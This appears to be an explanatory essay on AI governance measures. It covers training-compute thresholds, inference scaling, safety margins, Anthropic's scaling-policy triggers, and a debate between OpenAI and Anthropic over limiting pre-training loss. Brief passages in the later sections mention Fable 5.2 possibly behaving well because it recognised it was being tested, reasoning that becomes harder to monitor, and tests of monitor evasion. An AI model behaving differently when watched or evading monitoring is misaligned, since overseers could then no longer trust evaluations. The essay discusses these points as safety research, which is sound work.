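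They also propose covering any model whose teacher exceeded the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. This would close a loophole without requiring an estimate of the gain, but regulators would need to find out about unreleased models.

The rule for inference compute is the hardest to apply. At the exchange rates Pistillo and Villalobos estimate, a model trained with 10²³ FLOP could reach the EU threshold in ordinary use, and one trained with 10²¹ or 10²² FLOP could do so in mathematics or programming. They acknowledge that it would be difficult to monitor the hundreds of models above 10²³ FLOP, and the even larger number above 10²². They also think the cost of extra inference may discourage developers from using it to avoid the law.

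If the total included inference, one model would have a different total for each user. A developer might know how much inference its own service allows, but not how much someone who has downloaded the weights will use. Erben and colleagues leave inference out of their proposed total for a similar reason, since the people who use these techniques are often not the developer. They would still count inference that forms part of training, such as the search that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used to choose moves in the games it learned from.

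### Inference scaling and the future of thresholds

Toby Ord argued in a March 2025 essay for Forethought that inference scaling could break the approach of governing AI by training compute. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. That is a gain of 1,000, and adjusting the EU threshold for it would lower the threshold to 10²² FLOP. People could reach such gains first on a few important tasks, where they can afford a very large budget per task.

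Ord took a milder position in the October 2025 version, published by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Ord concluded that inference scaling doesn't necessarily mean abandoning thresholds, because models with a lot of training compute can use extra inference too, and the most capable models will probably still need both.

Ord suggests keeping a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for all models and adding a lower one, such as 10²⁴, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from large amounts of inference. This would avoid burdening models that can't use the extra compute. Ord acknowledges that it would also add complexity and blur the clear line that makes thresholds attractive. Now that reasoning training is common among leading models, many developers would face the lower threshold.

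Ruiloba Portilla is more optimistic, because benchmark scores levelled off as models used more tokens, and models with more training compute did better at every token budget. If that continues, training compute limits how much a model can gain from extra thinking. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that thresholds are still viable but should allow for the possible jump in ability, and does not settle how large an allowance MIRI's limits need.

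The disagreement with Ord is mostly about where the gains stop. At the exchange rate that Ruiloba Portilla reports, 10,000 times more inference would give a gain of about 700, not far from Ord's 1,000. Ord's example fails only if performance levels off before the model can use that much inference. The benchmark data supports such a plateau for single attempts at a problem, but not for repeated sampling.

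Ruiloba Portilla is more worried about developers using long reasoning to produce training data for the next model. The cost of running one set of benchmarks has fallen about 73-fold a year by the median estimate, which suggests that such data is becoming much cheaper to generate. The EU recital counts the compute used to generate synthetic data towards the total. Erben and colleagues would exclude this compute when other developers could reuse the data, partly because regulators can't easily tell which model produced it, though they acknowledge that the recital suggests otherwise. Under their approach, a developer could use a great deal of compute to generate data and report only the compute used to train on it.

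Epoch AI and the writers from Google DeepMind think simple updates to the thresholds are probably insufficient. Regulators could lower the thresholds periodically if only pre-training methods had improved, they write, but developers now combine reasoning training, teacher models, synthetic data and reward models. Little is known about how much each contributes or how they interact, and one value of k can't represent all these combinations. The essay recommends more research on compute measures, along with broader testing and rules for particular applications or organisations.

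### Raising the threshold, or using it as a first filter

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold instead, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published their study as one of several by outside experts, without endorsing their views. Erben and colleagues agree that more efficient methods are a reason to lower the threshold. But society may adapt to abilities that once seemed dangerous, and regulators can assess only so many models. A lower threshold would cover many older models and leave regulators less time for the most advanced ones.

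If a small model turns out to be dangerous, the Commission can designate it as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or impact, even if it is below the threshold. This is more precise than dividing the threshold by k because it affects one model at a time. But it works only if the Commission learns what the model can do, and nobody is obliged to report that a new scaffold has made a small model much more capable.

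They also say that thresholds would become ineffective if companies kept the same pre-trained models and improved them with post-training that used little compute. In 2025 they saw no sign of this. OpenAI's apparent reuse of GPT-4o as the base for several later models looks like at least part of that development. But although reasoning training used little compute at first, developers scaled it up, and more of the improvement then came with compute that the EU counts.

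Ansari takes a position between lowering thresholds and abandoning them. Training compute is still a useful first filter for models that may be highly capable, but other rules have to cover what happens after training. On this view, the threshold doesn't need to account for every possible enhancement or rely on an exact k, but it does need to be low enough that most dangerous models get a closer look.

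How low that is depends on what happens after a mistake. In the EU, the provider of a model above the threshold can present evidence that it doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it. Both routes let regulators correct a poorly chosen threshold by looking at the model itself. Ord notes that California's law doesn't allow a similar switch from compute to tested abilities, so an error in its threshold is harder to fix. Under MIRI's ban, a limit that is too high could allow a dangerous model. A limit that is too low would stop developers from training some models, so nobody could test whether those models were safe.

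## Safety margins, capability tests and limits on pre-training loss

Testing a model directly avoids many of the problems with compute thresholds, because the result doesn't depend on how the model became capable. But a test covers only the prompts, tools and training that the testers used, and other people may find better ones while the model is still in use.

### How large a safety margin should be

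Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer" to allow for improvements made after training. Developers would apply protective measures to a model while its tested abilities were still below the level considered dangerous.

The size of the margin depends on how much later techniques will add. Suppose they will have a gain of G over the techniques used in the test, and the score rises by b points with each tenfold increase in training compute. Then

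margin = b × log₁₀(G)

If a score of 70% would be dangerous, b is 20 and G is 10, the margin is 20 points, and protective measures should start at 50%.

If G was measured on the same test, converting to compute was unnecessary. The number of points the techniques add was already known, and it was converted into a factor of compute using b, which the formula then converts back into points. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is useful here only for applying a gain measured on one test to another, such as from mathematics to virology. That assumes the gain is the same on both, which is often false. With b at 20, gpt-oss-20b's gains from high reasoning effort imply a margin of at least 19 points in mathematics but only 3 in conversations about health.

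A developer who runs a model on its own servers can retest it and add safeguards or withdraw it. The margin then has to cover only the gains made between tests and during the time needed to respond. If gains grow g-fold a year and these two periods total t years, then G = g^t. With Eli and Joel's range of 4- to 40-fold a year, half a year gives a 2- to 6-fold gain and a margin of 6 to 16 points.

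A developer can't withdraw a model once it has released the weights, so there is no obvious value for t. Five years at the same rates would give a gain of between 1,000 and 100 million, and a margin of 60 to 160 points on a 100-point scale. Gains for a single model surely can't grow that fast for that long, but nobody knows where they stop, so a margin for released weights depends on a guess about the largest gain anyone will ever achieve with the model.

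Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which set out when the company's models needed stronger safeguards, set a margin without needing an estimate of G. One of its thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic chose an easier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person 2 to 8 hours. A model that couldn't do those tasks was safely below the threshold. Anthropic aimed to have stronger security in place, or nearly in place, by the time a model reached the checkpoint. This approach relies on a judgement about the order in which abilities appear.

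### Tests triggered by effective compute

Thorough tests take time, so a developer needs a rule for when to repeat them. Under the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

An October 2024 rewrite lengthened the interval to six months. By the May 2025 version, a model needed full testing if it was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive it. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, judged by automated tests in risky fields, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Anthropic explained that it measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. Davidson and colleagues had proposed the CEG 17 months earlier, but their estimates were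 too rough to replace the six-month criterion.

The two triggers weren't equally strict. Six months of post-training improvements amounts to a factor of only 1.7 at Anthropic's informal estimate of a 3-fold gain each year, but about 6 at the top of Eli and Joel's range. The policy also didn't combine the triggers, so a model with 3.9 times the effective compute and five months of other improvements would have set off neither, although its total gain would be about 6-fold by Anthropic's estimate.

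Outsiders disagreed about what "effective compute" meant. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said the model was more capable than Claude 3 Opus but had not reached the fourfold trigger. One could check this by multiplying the model's training compute by the efficiency of its training methods, as measured on compute-optimal models, or by estimating how much compute a reference model would need to perform as well.

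The two readings give different results for a small model trained on far more text than is compute-optimal. Suppose a developer keeps its methods the same and uses 6 times as much compute as before, but a compute-optimal model would have needed only 3 times as much to reach the same performance. Effective compute has risen 6-fold on the first reading, which triggers a test, but only 3-fold on the second, which doesn't.

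Anthropic's pre-training losses, published in December 2026, allow a rough check of the second reading. 机器之心 gives a loss of 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, as in the 2020 scaling laws, the drop corresponds to about 3 times the compute. With the exponent of −0.15 that Pistillo and Villalobos assumed, it corresponds to about 1.5 times. Both multiples are below four, so Anthropic's statement is plausible, although neither exponent comes from Anthropic's data.

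A trigger based on loss would miss nearly everything that happens after pre-training. The 2025 wording avoided this problem by referring to test results. But expressing a better test result as a multiple of compute requires the same conversion as the CEG, so it also depends on the slope of the baseline.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this system with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which is built around Risk Reports that assess the dangers of the company's models as a whole. If a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the previous report, Anthropic must publish a discussion of how the risks change, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outside summary. That phrase leaves more to judgement than the earlier factor of four, though that factor was less exact than it looked. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the first version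 had also committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability.

### Testing with the best available enhancements

The 2023 policy placed a model in the first dangerous category if it already had a hazardous ability, or could gain one through post-training for less than 1% of the total training cost. Anthropic defined post-training as the best techniques it knew of, including fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and prompts.

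Such a test doesn't need a CEG, because the score already includes the effect of the techniques. It also works on tasks where the gain is undefined, such as those that require laboratory equipment.

Whether the 1% limit is high enough depends on who enhances the model. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, 1% is 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the compute used to train GPT-3. At the price Pistillo and Villalobos used, that would cost about $1 million. This is generous for an individual or small group with a stolen copy, but far too low for a company that builds on an open model, as Cursor did with Composer 2.5.

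Testers also can't be sure they have found the best scaffold or allowed enough tokens, so a failed attempt to draw out an ability is weaker evidence than a successful one.

The 2025 policy required Anthropic to look further ahead. The company had to judge whether a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", which meant allowing for foreseeable advances but not surprising ones. If it couldn't make the case that this was unlikely, it had to treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold.

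This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is sensible when estimates are so uncertain. But deciding what would be surprising still requires a forecast, and someone forecasting in 2023 could easily have missed reasoning training. Thorough testing reduces the margin a developer needs, because the margin then has to cover only techniques the testers didn't have. For released weights, that margin could still be large.

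### Pachocki's case for limiting loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit that developers could check before post-training begins. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Progress in prediction should therefore indicate which abilities to expect.

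The proposed measure is pre-training loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. The loss on a text is the average over all its tokens. OpenAI measured it on a held-out sample of its own code.

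GPT-4o has a loss of 0.904 on that sample, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the right token. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, or about 47%. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes in full a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where the probability is about 50%. An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 in November. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, the rate that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated for 2026, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in two to three months and to 0.68 in about four.

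Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring.

机器之心 lists several of Pachocki's reasons for using loss for this purpose. Loss sums up a broad range of abilities in one number and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. It can provide early signs of abilities that nobody has tested for yet, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, a stage that may carry risks of its own. Unlike training compute, it reflects improvements in methods and data. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss now tracks ability much better than total training compute does.

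Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspected the shape of OpenAI's curve was an artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledged its sample was small. Newer models also train on more code, which could exaggerate their progress on a sample of code. Comparing models from different companies is even harder because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.63. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, so comparing losses per token would make them look closer to the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of words or characters fixes this.

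### Equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan replied on 4 December 2026 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and setting out three drawbacks of using pre-training loss as a limit. The most basic is that reinforcement learning doesn't affect this loss. Prompts, tools and scaffolds don't affect it either, so it leaves out the improvements that the CEG is meant to measure.

The table shows figures from Kaplan's article, as 机器之心 reports them. The last column is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. The two companies measured loss on different data, so only losses from the same company are comparable.

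| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (the October 2024 version of 3.5) | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The index rose by 10.5 points from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet with no change in loss, and by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with hardly any change. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

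These differences can be converted into very rough compute-equivalent gains. Epoch AI's index for frontier models has risen by about 16.6 points a year. If training compute grew 5-fold a year and methods became 6 times as efficient each year, effective compute grew 30-fold a year, which implies a slope of about 11 points per tenfold increase. The gain would then be about 9 from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet, 24 from GPT-4o to o1, and 90 from GPT-4o to o3. If the slope were 50% steeper, the gains would be about 4, 8 and 20. The estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 broadly agree with Ho and Berg's tenfold estimate for reasoning models, but they depend on a slope that nobody has measured directly.

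Loss can also improve without a matching change in the index. OpenAI's loss has fallen 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026 than before, depending on how one fits the trend. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found no corresponding break in either Epoch AI's index or its own. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from three METR researchers. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and improving that skill can raise benchmark scores while barely changing loss. If OpenAI's earlier progress came mainly from that skill and its recent progress more from pre-training, the index could rise steadily even though loss began to fall faster.

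### Gaming the limit and shifting to reinforcement learning

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make loss look worse than it is. They could change how the learning rate declines at the end of training, add other objectives, or leave the model unaccustomed to the format of the test text. None of these changes has to weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for a low loss. To lower a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse model or report false scores, which auditors could more easily detect. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial.

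The third objection is that developers who couldn't improve pre-training might use smaller base models and much more reinforcement learning, or even move ordinary text prediction into post-training. Kaplan considers that more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave and heavy optimisation amplifies the problem. In an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training together, those with stronger pre-training misbehaved less, with misbehaviour scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

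This is weak evidence, as Kaplan acknowledges. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, and may have behaved well for that reason. Pachocki's concern points the other way, because OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without a written chain of thought, which makes their reasoning harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will improve too. Neither company has shown which effect is larger.

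### How much progress a loss limit would allow

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how quickly models improve when loss stays the same. The data cover 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov corrected for differences in tokens and fitted

index = a + b × loss + c × release date

where c is the yearly improvement at a fixed loss. It came to 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that pace would have continued with no progress in loss. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text instead of code, which weakens the objection to OpenAI's choice of sample.

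Using the rough slopes above, 6.9 points a year from everything other than loss is a compute-equivalent gain of about 2.5 to 4 times a year, close to Anthropic's informal 3-fold figure for post-training. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to the leading closed models, especially if a limit on pre-training loss leaves post-training and inference compute as the only ways to improve. Developers would then put more effort into both, so the likely effect of a limit is smaller than halving the pace, which is closer to the most it could achieve.

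A fixed limit on loss would also become less strict over time. After two years at 6.9 points a year, models at the limit would be almost 14 points more capable, nearly the difference between GPT-4o and o1. Developers could allow for this by stopping at a higher loss from the start, but they would need to forecast post-training gains to choose that loss.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements taken after post-training: a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The index would include the effect of any enhancements the testers used, without converting them into compute, but it would miss enhancements developed after the test. Kaplan also wants independent evaluators inside the companies, with access to unreleased models. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3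 on its index, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, its best public model.
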